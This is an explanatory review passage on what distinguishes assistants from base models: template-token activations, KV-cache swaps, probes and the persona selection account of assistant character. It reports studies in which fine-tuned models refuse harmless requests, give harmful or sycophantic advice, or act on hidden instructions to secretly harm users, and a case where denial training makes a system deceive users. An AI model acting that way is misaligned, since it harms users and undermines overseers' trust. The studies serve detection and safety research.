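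In these terms, the earlier findings are compatible. A short program produces most of the improvement, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but the rest can take far more information, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, so the program presumably contained a complete set of new parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that changing only the output layer gave longer programs and lower scores than other methods, so Chen and colleagues' results don't show that mathematics needs a lot of new information.

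Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. The smaller Olmo base model needed about 5 million bits for its best score on GSM8K and 25 million for its best score on the format rules. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. SmolLM3's best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on the format rules. But the post-training of both models had included training data for these two tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the reduction in program length may come from training on these specific tasks.

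The measure also leaves out how hard it is to find the program. A short password can still take years to guess. The researchers could draw on 395,000 mathematics examples, and they had a larger, fully trained model write the answers in their training set for the format rules. The 545-byte program shows that the base model lacked very little information, but not that a developer could have supplied that information without a large amount of data and many attempts.

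The definition also doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score must be for adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose to report the whole range rather than set a threshold.

### What base models have already seen

A simpler explanation for why base models need so little instruction training is that they have already had some during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. Chatbot conversations on the web also end up in the training text by accident, as the Qwen base model's reply about Paris suggested. If a model has already trained on a million exchanges between users and assistants, a thousand more may only bring out behavior it has already learned.

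Hewitt and colleagues tested two base models to check whether these effects depended on instruction data in pretraining. They had no assurance that Llama-2-7B was trained without such data, but the Allen Institute had not intentionally included any in the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B. Response tuning had similar win rates, 43.3% with Llama and 43.7% with OLMo, and arithmetic training worked better with OLMo. These effects therefore don't require deliberate instruction data in pretraining. Accidental instruction data is harder to exclude because ordinary web pages contain many questions followed by answers. LIMA's training set came largely from such pages.

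Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced the problem in another way. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 trained them in several stages and published the models from each stage along with the training data. The researchers mostly used the versions from the end of the first stage, which avoids any instruction data in the later stages of pretraining. The first stage may still contain some, but other researchers can at least search for it because the data is public.

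OpenAI's GPT-3 came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so its pretraining text can't have included conversations with modern assistants. When Ouyang and colleagues gave it a prompt with examples, it still lost 71% of comparisons with InstructGPT. In 2023, Lin and colleagues used a prompt to bring Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B level with their official assistants. Better pretraining and a better prompt could explain the difference, but so could assistant-like text in the newer models' data. Separating these explanations would require pretraining the same model twice, with and without such text, and then giving both versions the same thousand examples.

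## Where inside the model do base models and assistants differ?

A 545-byte program brought one base model close to its best score in school mathematics, so post-training might also make a small, easily located change inside a network. Three studies have looked for this change, and each found much of it at the few positions just before the reply. The chat template fills those positions in an assistant's input, so special tokens may carry much of the difference between base models and assistants.

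### How earlier text reaches the next token

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 26 to 48 in the models relevant here. Each position in the text has its own activations. They start as the token's embedding, and every layer updates them. The output layer uses only the activations at the last position.

Positions affect one another only through attention. From a position's activations, each layer computes three more lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions up to that point, and converts the results to weights that add up to one. Leaving out a scaling constant, position j gets the weight

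a_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ exp(q · k_i)

and the current position receives the sum of a_j v_j over all positions. A key therefore determines how much attention a position gets, and a value is what the position passes on.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Serving software stores them in the KV cache, and the user's words can affect later tokens only through these stored keys and values.

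The token that opens a user's message has the same activations whatever the user writes, because it comes before the message. The tokens that close the message and open the assistant's reply come after it, so their activations can hold information about what the user wants.

Researchers can record and overwrite any of a model's activations. In patching, they run two related models on the same text, copy activations from one into the other at chosen positions, and see how the output changes.

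### Features found only in the assistant

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at its middle layer. Their tool, a crosscoder, describes the activations of both models as sums of features from one shared dictionary:

base activations ≈ Σ f_j b_j

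assistant activations ≈ Σ f_j c_j

Here f_j is how active feature j is at a given position, and b_j and c_j are the directions that represent it in the base model and the assistant. The formulas leave out a constant for each model. The dictionary has 73,728 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. If b_j is close to zero, the feature helps to describe only the assistant.

The usual way of training a crosscoder makes base models and assistants look much more different than they are. It produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the assistant, but about two thirds of them were also in the base model. With a better training rule, Minder and colleagues found 134 assistant-only features, or 0.2% of the dictionary, and only one of these was also in the base model.

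Many of the 134 features have a recognisable meaning. One was active for a question about how the Giants had played the day before, which the model couldn't know, but not for a question about who the Giants are. Another was strongly active when a user asked for a detailed apple cake recipe, weakly active for a very short recipe, and inactive for a one-sentence recipe. The table shows how often some of these features were active at template positions.

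| What the feature responds to | Share of its activations at template positions |
|---|---|
| A refusal by the model | 96.6% |
| A request for detail | 93.3% |
| A joke | 68.3% |
| A request for a summary | 49.7% |
| A question that needs information the model lacks | 38.7% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27.0% |
| A false statement by the user | 16.0% |

Of the 134 features, 40% were active mainly at template positions, and 67% had at least a third of their activations there, although template tokens make up only a small part of most conversations.

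A feature can be active somewhere without affecting the output, so Minder and colleagues also tested how much these positions affect it. They ran the lower half of the base model on 512 conversations with replies by the assistant, and passed the resulting activations to the upper half of the assistant. They then measured how far this hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the assistant's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In a second version, the hybrid used the assistant's activations at the template positions and the base model's everywhere else.

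| Where the hybrid had the assistant's activations | KL divergence, whole reply | KL divergence, tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Template positions | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 |

The template positions alone closed about half of the gap over the whole reply and 70% of it over the first nine tokens counted. Minder and colleagues left out the first token because the hybrid predicts it directly from a template position, so counting it would have inflated the result. The original gap was 3.5 times as large over these nine tokens as over the whole reply, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that an assistant's choices differ most from its base model's at the start of a reply.

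These figures cover only part of the difference, because every hybrid used the assistant's upper layers. Some of the gain may also have come simply from replacing bad activations. If a base model has rarely seen the turn markers, its activations there may be close to meaningless, and replacing them would help even if the assistant stored nothing special there. In Llama models, some template tokens had such unusual embeddings that the researchers substituted ordinary symbols. They report no such problem with Gemma, so this objection is weaker for the main experiment.

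A crosscoder also can't show whether post-training created a feature or made an existing one active in new places. But the step from base model to assistant seems unusual. Minder and colleagues compared an assistant with a version trained further on medicine, and a reasoning model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The better method found no features unique to the newer model in either comparison.

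### Swapping the stored context

Activations at template positions might matter because they change how the model later generates the reply. Loos and Eberle (2026) tested this in *KV-Cache Patching* by having one model generate a reply from another model's stored context.

The model they call "base" in each pair is already an assistant. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuned copies of each on 12 narrow tasks. Their results therefore concern changes to an assistant, and apply to pretrained models only by analogy. Below, "original" means the assistant before fine-tuning and "copy" means the fine-tuned version.

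| Kind of behavior | What the copies learned | Original with the copy's context | Copy with the original's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, showing working when told not to | Behavior mostly appears | Behavior mostly disappears |
| Dispositions | Harmful attitudes after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims about geography | Behavior appears to a substantial degree | Behavior mostly disappears |
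| Capabilities | Extracting records, parsing sentences into a formal notation, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation | Mostly no gain | Ability mostly remains |

In the German test, for example, both models read the same English prompt. The original had not been trained to answer in German, but it did so when its stored context came from the copy. The rates for harmful attitudes were much lower throughout. After training on bad medical advice, the Qwen2.5 copy gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the copy's context for the prompt and the reply so far.

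There were some exceptions. Lowercase writing reached only about 48% in the original Qwen2.5, and the Llama copy kept showing its working whichever context it had. Replacing the copy's context with the original's throughout both the prompt and the reply also damaged some capabilities. In sentence parsing, 17–41% of outputs then became repetitive.

Loos and Eberle also transferred the context one token at a time. At each point they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the original and the copy, and calculated

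s = D_original / (D_original + D_copy)

where each D is the KL divergence from that model. The score is 0 when the probabilities match the original's and 1 when they match the copy's. It did not rise evenly. In Qwen2.5, the score for German rose sharply during the system message, at some template tokens and at the pieces of the name "Qwen". It hardly changed during the user's message, then rose again at the template tokens before the reply. For the dispositions, the last prompt token made an especially large difference.

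Qwen3.5 had no system message, so its result is easier to interpret. With the copy's context through the end of the user's message, the score for conventions and dispositions was only 0.02 to 0.17. Nearly all of the change came from the last nine tokens, all part of the template.

This training computed the loss only on the replies, so nothing directly required the copies to process the prompt differently. But the replies attend to the prompt, so an adjustment at a prompt position that is the same in every example can affect every reply. Loos and Eberle point out that the most influential tokens were identical across all the training examples, and some of them, such as the pieces of "Qwen", are ordinary text. A special token is a convenient place for such a change because it appears in every conversation, but any fixed phrase might work.

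Training affects how much a copy depends on its stored context. At the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the Qwen2.5 copy stopped answering in German when given the original's context. At ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%. These copies used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. When Loos and Eberle trained all the parameters at the standard rate, the copy still answered in German about 60% of the time. At three times that rate, it did so 97% of the time, while the original answered in German only 21% of the time when given the copy's context.

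So stronger training moved the behavior from the stored context into the weights that generate the reply. This weakens the analogy with pretrained models, since assistant developers usually train all the parameters and use far more than the 3,000 or 4,000 examples in the convention tasks.

The results for capabilities changed less. Even at ten times the standard rate, the copy's context gave the original no ability to parse sentences or extract records. But Loos and Eberle cite work by Gupta and colleagues (2026) in which a stored context trained for the purpose matched ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. So keys and values can carry capabilities, though ordinary fine-tuning mostly doesn't store them there.

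### What a model represents and what it answers

A model may give a false answer because it lacks the information, or because the information is in its activations but doesn't reach the answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes these two cases in six pretrained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. Both versions of each model received the same plain prompt, without a chat template.

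To find out what information the activations contained, Laubrock trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct label from a model's activations. To score the answers, Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two permitted words and calculated

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

In a test of whether a person or an AI wrote a text, AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text. The function z converts this probability to standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and a negative d′ means the model tends to give human texts the higher "AI" scores.

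The probes did well on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, with a median d′ of 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered their sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

The models' activations contained clues to who wrote a text, but the clues differed between kinds of text, so the models had no single signal of AI writing to use. A probe trained on newspaper articles tended to score chat messages written by people as more AI-like than those written by AI. A classifier that used only word frequencies also did as well as the probes, so these results are not enough to conclude that the models identified who wrote the texts.

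The second test is more convincing because word frequencies aren't enough to pass it. Laubrock had the models judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest possible d′ was 4.54, and the probes reached it in all six base models.

| Model | Base model's answers | After instruction tuning | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
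| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | no version released | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, and instruction tuning corrected their judgements. The other two base models in the table didn't have this problem, so not all base models misread negation. Post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse at handling negation.

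Laubrock also trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In both faulty base models, it ranked true and false statements backward. This suggests that the models' general representation of truth responded to the mismatch between Bokaro and China but was unaffected by the word "not". After instruction tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

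Laubrock patched the tuned model's activations into the Apertus base model at layer 16, halfway through the network. The patch covered the positions after the statement, which held only an instruction to answer in one word and the cue "Answer:". It raised the base model's d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for that smaller set of statements. The decline in judging authorship also came from the positions after the text. On the textbook summaries, patching those positions lowered the base model's score from 0.43 to −0.42, while patching the text itself changed nothing.

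But the change didn't always begin there. In OLMo 2, the activations of the negated statement alone transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. The highest share at any layer was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B, although the Gemma base models rarely used the permitted answer words. For authorship, Laubrock also joined the first 8 layers of the tuned Apertus model to the upper 24 layers of the base model, which lowered d′ from 0.43 to −0.50. Post-training therefore changed some early processing too, and its results had reached the positions before the answer by the middle of the network.

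The training data may explain why one judgement improved and the other got worse. The instruction-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the effect of such examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 general conversations and about 2,000 judgements of news articles.

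| Added examples | d′ on new news articles | d′ on chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.21 |
| A different question in the same layout | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Models trained on random labels learned to answer with the permitted words almost every time, but their judgements stayed near chance. Models trained on correct labels learned to judge news but got worse at judging chat messages, where the clues were different. None of the added training sets reproduced the full decline seen in the official OLMo 2 assistant, so the cause of that decline is still uncertain.

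### A special token as a learned switch

These results suggest that a special token can act as a learned switch. Training changes the activations at its position, and attention carries their effect to later positions, where they make a behavior more likely that the network can already produce. The mathematics of attention helps to explain why this works better for conventions than for capabilities. Suppose a layer adds a marker with the value v_m, and the marker gets the weight a_m. The result is

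new output = (1 − a_m) × old output + a_m v_m

If the marker takes 20% of the attention (a_m = 0.2), all the other positions keep 80% of their former weight, so the proportions among them stay the same. The marker can push every reply toward German, but in that layer it can't make the model attend more to the quantities in a sum and less to the prices. It can shift this balance indirectly by changing the queries in later layers, but Petrov and colleagues (2024), whose proof Loos and Eberle cite, found that this effect is limited too.

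The formula treats the marker's value as fixed, which is true only of markers that come before the user's message. The value of a later marker can depend on the message, so the same marker can switch on a detailed answer for one request and a refusal for another. Researchers have also found directions in the activations for refusal and persona traits, and a marker could switch behavior by adding one of these directions.

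The switch doesn't have to be a special token. Laubrock's prompts had no template, but the repair of negation still appeared at the words before the answer. Most of the decline in judging authorship also appeared without a template. The decline averaged 0.34 with the plain prompt and, based on Laubrock's figures, about 0.44 when the assistants had their own templates. The second comparison is less clean because the template version included a system message.

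The token is also not enough without training, as the Baidu experiment showed for stopping. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, the original model and the copy read the same tokens, but only the copy produced the new behavior, because it processed them differently. This supports the hypothesis that special tokens can't fix content failures on their own. After training, a template position can also carry a fault, such as a tendency to give harmful advice.

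A switch at the template positions leaves much of the difference unexplained. In Gemma, patching in the assistant's activations at those positions left about 30% of the gap over the early tokens and half of it over the whole reply, which Minder and colleagues call "non-negligible". The remainder may be larger over the whole reply because the template mostly determines how a reply begins, while later tokens depend more on how the assistant processes the user's words and its own. Patching also shows only where a difference is at a given layer, not how it arose. The activations at a closing marker may already reflect how the changed weights processed the user's message, so even the part that template positions explain isn't necessarily a simple switch.

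None of the three studies ran a direct test, which would transfer only the template positions from an assistant to its pretrained base model, let the base model write whole replies, and score them separately for format, truthfulness, refusals and arithmetic. In the closest experiment, which Loos and Eberle describe, Zhiwei Lin and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the stored context of their own base models, and most of the assistants became more harmful. The swap wasn't limited to template positions, so it can't show how much those contributed. But the values mattered more than the keys, so the harm came more from what the earlier positions passed on than from how much attention they received.

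## Where does the assistant's character come from?

Template positions can activate a disposition only if training has already produced it. A base model has no settled character. It writes as whichever speaker the text implies, so the same network can continue a politician's speech, a forum argument or a page of chatbot output.

Marks and colleagues show this with a story from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda hopes that David, a former colleague, will recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict this text well, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. But these wants and beliefs belong to the characters, and the next document may have entirely different ones.

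The earlier sum over kinds of document also works for speakers, with a weight for each possible speaker. These weights change as text is added, including text the model writes itself. This is probably how the Qwen base model shifted from writing as a traveller to writing as a chatbot in its reply about Paris.

### From simulators to persona selection

The pseudonymous writer janus popularised this view in the 2022 essay "Simulators". The essay separates the model, which works like a simulation engine for text, from the characters that appear in its output. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) similarly described chatbots as playing a role. On both accounts, a chatbot's statement that it is afraid is primarily evidence about the character rather than the network.

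An assistant is more consistent than this picture might suggest, since it plays much the same character in millions of conversations. After post-training, according to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the assistant is no longer one fleeting role among many but "a privileged persona". Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is an account of how it gets that position. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible personas, and post-training changes the distribution by serving as evidence about which persona the assistant is. In symbols:

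p(persona | training) ∝ p(persona) × p(y₁ | x₁, persona) × p(y₂ | x₂, persona) × …

In the training data, each x is a user's message and each y is the reply. Training shifts weight toward the personas that would probably have given those replies.

We should predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply. After researchers trained one model to use outdated names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States has 38 states. Training on code with security holes made models express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, in which case a person who wrote it would just be following instructions.

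A model can learn how a persona behaves from descriptions alone. Another group trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

It would count against the theory if the assistant behaved unlike any person or fictional character, or if its internal representations had nothing in common with those of characters in the pretraining text. But an odd output can hardly refute the theory, because Marks and colleagues allow for new abilities to develop in post-training, different personas to appear in different contexts, and the model to portray a character badly. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 and then answered that this was incorrect, they suggested that the model was trying to combine two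 contradictory beliefs about the assistant.

One of their experiments counts against the view's most extreme version, in which an assistant is still a pure predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that asked for a probability problem if a coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so post-training had changed what the model predicted even where the assistant wasn't speaking.

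### What base models already contain

If post-training selects a persona, the base model should already contain its ingredients. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for them in the model's activations. They had the assistants Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. Each role answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts. They then compared the average activations with those from the assistants' ordinary answers:

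v = average of h_default − average of h_role

This direction, the Assistant Axis, has roles such as consultant and analyst near the assistant end and hermit, ghost and bard near the other. Adding or subtracting a multiple of v changes who seems to be speaking. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

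To see what the axis meant before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions about themselves, so the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength. When steered toward the assistant end, both models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

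So the direction that distinguishes the assistant already represented helpful people. The experiment is less conclusive about how the assistant's character formed, because the researchers had to look at the finished assistant to find the direction. A base model may have many other directions that would also produce sensible characters.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided this problem by extracting directions from the base model itself. They looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in 17 saved versions (checkpoints) from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. For evil, they had the model continue two kinds of description, one of a character called Alex who intends to cause harm and one of a harmless character. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. The persona vector was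 the difference between the base model's average activations on the two sets of continuations that remained.

The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed sooner, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text. Evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end. The early vectors still steered the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the base model's final vectors was only about 0.3, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random directions in a space this large score close to 0. The same general pattern appeared in a second model, Apertus-8B.

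Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume." This goes further than their results. Models that become harmless assistants can also write as evil characters, so the ability to play a role doesn't determine the assistant's persona. The study examined when four traits form, but not how a model comes to favor some over others. In post-training, instruction tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, and preference training weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors.

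### Reading an assistant's hidden intention

The theory also implies that a base model should recognise a post-trained model's persona from its writing. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested this with OLMo-3 7B. Amram gave the assistant version a hidden instruction, such as to love owls or to secretly want to harm the user while acting helpful and honest. The assistant then continued number sequences or answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas. Amram removed answers that mentioned anything revealing and had a model remove any that looked harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's.

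The base model then scored each response x twice, after two different descriptions of the assistant that might have written it:

Λ = log P(x | description A) − log P(x | description B)

A positive score favors A. One response is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 responses. For comparison, he gave the OLMo assistant and GPT-4.1 the responses and asked which instruction had produced them. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

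| Instructions compared | Base model's scores | OLMo assistant, asked | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, number sequences | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, number sequences | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no instruction, number sequences | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Secret harm or no instruction, text | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The base model could also distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish to be the user's closest friend when given text (AUC 0.88), but not when given number sequences (AUC 0.52).

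These results fit the persona selection model well, because a base model with no access to the hidden instruction assigned the responses a higher probability after a description of the right character. But the comparison with the assistant changes both the model and the way of questioning it. When Amram had the OLMo assistant score the owl and train sequences by their probability, using the real instructions, it did even better than the base model. The information was in the assistant too, but asking for it in words didn't reveal it. The method only compares descriptions, so an auditor would also need to guess the hidden intention well enough to describe it.

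### Traits picked up from stories

So far, the assistant seems to be made from characters in the pretraining data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether new characters can change it afterward, by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In some stories, the person being helped becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. All the characters were human, and the loss covered only the story text.

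When the training set included just 100 such stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of later conversations in which a simulated user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The test conversations covered subjects such as medicine, finance and home safety, and none of the scenarios came from the stories.

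Preferences transferred to the model even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted through gestures and metaphors that the helpers liked or disliked the work. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on these stories and then had it choose between tasks.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
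|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no logic puzzles, so the model had learned something broader than an attitude to spreadsheets.

The assistant was also more likely to adopt habits from characters who resembled it. Half the stories in one dataset had a polite, helpful character who began talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows in the same situation. The researchers swapped the animals to check that neither was easier to learn. After training, Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it adopted the dismissive character's habit more often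 than the helpful one's. A fine-tuned base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, showed largely the same pattern when examples in its prompt set up a helpful or a dismissive speaker.

The same method revealed a similarity nobody had trained for, between GPT-4.1 and characters from prestigious universities. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the helper's university and filled it in only at the end, so the characters were otherwise alike. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters with Yale mugs or MIT diplomas at a rate of 49.6%, compared with 21.7% for characters from less prestigious universities. Whether a character was human seemed to matter less, since stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect in preliminary tests.

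*Story Imprinting* supports the idea that a model represents its assistant in much the same way as it represents people in stories. It also complicates the idea of selection, because a story about Alex and John isn't direct evidence about the assistant, and no familiar type of person talks about bees whenever someone says "don't". The model seems to have attached a new habit to helpful speakers in general, including the assistant. The researchers suggest that the model matches its internal state in a conversation to similar states in the stories.

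The stories were much more concentrated than they would be in any real training set. Simple triggered habits survived when the stories were mixed with other data, but the base model's preference for similar characters became much weaker if the mixture resembled pretraining data.

### Does a persona explain anything?

A sceptic could say that "persona" only names a pattern in the outputs. If a model behaves maliciously after training, we say it has a malicious persona, and if it doesn't, we say it has a careless one. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues made this objection about insecure code. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so the theory could have explained harmless models after training just as easily. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the training examples look far worse than ordinary mistakes, and that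 the test is whether malice becomes more common than before, even if it stays rare.

Both arguments depend on numbers that neither side has. Suppose 20% of the model's possible coders are careless, 1% are malicious and 79% are competent. Suppose also that careless coders leave a security hole in a given piece of code 30% of the time, malicious ones 90% of the time and competent ones 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after one insecure example the coder is careless with probability 78% and malicious with probability 12%. After ten independent insecure examples, the probability of malice is over 99.9%. But if careless coders also left a hole 90% of the time, no number of examples would make malice more likely than carelessness.

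With thousands of training examples, the equation would usually predict near certainty about one type of character, but the models trained on insecure code express malice only occasionally. So the persona selection model may predict the direction of a change, but taken literally it predicts the size poorly. As the reader admitted, the bird names are harder for the sceptic to explain away.

Experiments that change a model's activations give better evidence that a persona is more than a label for outputs. If it were only a label, we would have no reason to expect a direction found in one set of answers to change behavior in others. Lu and colleagues tested this with conversations that pull assistants out of character. Over up to 15 turns, their three assistants stayed close to their usual position on the axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted from that position in conversations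 that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, so the drift was largely a response to what the user had just written.

Lu and colleagues then limited the drift in Qwen and Llama. At certain layers, they replaced the activations h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v has length one. If h is already far enough toward the assistant end, the second term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula moves h up to the limit τ. This reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the limit by their results on these tests, so the figure may be slightly optimistic.

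This is causal evidence that something like a persona affects behavior. Beckmann and Butlin propose that a combination of many persona vectors could specify a model's general dispositions in a conversation. Their proposal is more precise and easier to test than the everyday idea of a character. It would still leave out a lot, because in ordinary conversations the directions that separate Lu and colleagues' roles accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably concerned the subject and wording of the replies.

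*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about relying on personas to make superintelligent AI safe, takes a middle position. It accepts that developers can select for human concepts such as "helpful" without much difficulty, but calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. Marks and colleagues give an example of what it could miss. If developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to play someone who lies, or it might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive users even though none of its characters would be lying.

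### Character training and persona data in pretraining

Role markers strongly affect whether the assistant appears, but they don't specify its values. Without any chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request "Please write me a poem about cats" with the technical data at the end of a programming notebook. In the story experiments, the assistant's preferences changed while the markers stayed the same, so its values must come from the training data.

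Developers usually supply these values after pretraining, in what they call character training. They write down the traits they want and train the model toward them. *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book traces the practice to early specifications such as helpful, honest and harmless. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, the specification is a list of principles in plain text. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. It also uses them to judge which of two answers is better, and developers use those judgments for preference training.

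The persona selection model can guide the choice of training examples. An assistant can protect confidential instructions by declining to reveal them or by denying that it knows them. The denial is a lie, so training on it may favor a persona that is more willing to lie in other situations.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced the assistant's persona during pretraining. They started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and selected about 10% of the documents, including all those a classifier rated harmful. Another model, guided by a written constitution, inserted a short first-person reflection on the preceding text into each selected document. A special assistant token introduced every reflection. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text.

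They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout pretraining, one with reflections only in its final stage, and one with none. All three then received the same 300,000 conversations, whose replies expressed the intended persona. The model without reflections therefore shows the effect of character training alone. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. The table shows the approximate advantage, in percentage points, of having reflections from the start.

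| Measure and comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas, compared with character training alone | 2 | 18 |
| Fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas, compared with reflections only at the end | 4 | 19 |
| More correct answers to hard questions about the constitution, compared with reflections only at the end | 7 | 14 |

The larger model with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other versions put learning and creativity first. But adding reflections only at the end of pretraining worked at least as well against attempts to obtain harmful answers.

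The benefit on moral dilemmas appeared only when the later conversations also expressed the persona, and it largely disappeared when they used the original replies from public datasets. Using the same assistant token in both stages made little difference, as we should expect if the token identifies the speaker and the model learns its values from the text.

Minder and colleagues also removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. Averaged over five articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never cited it. Some of what the assistant said must therefore have come from pretraining, although citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

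Further training could weaken the new character. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all versions made worse moral choices, although those with the early reflections still did best. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Including 3,000 of the earlier safety examples in the chemistry training largely prevented both problems.

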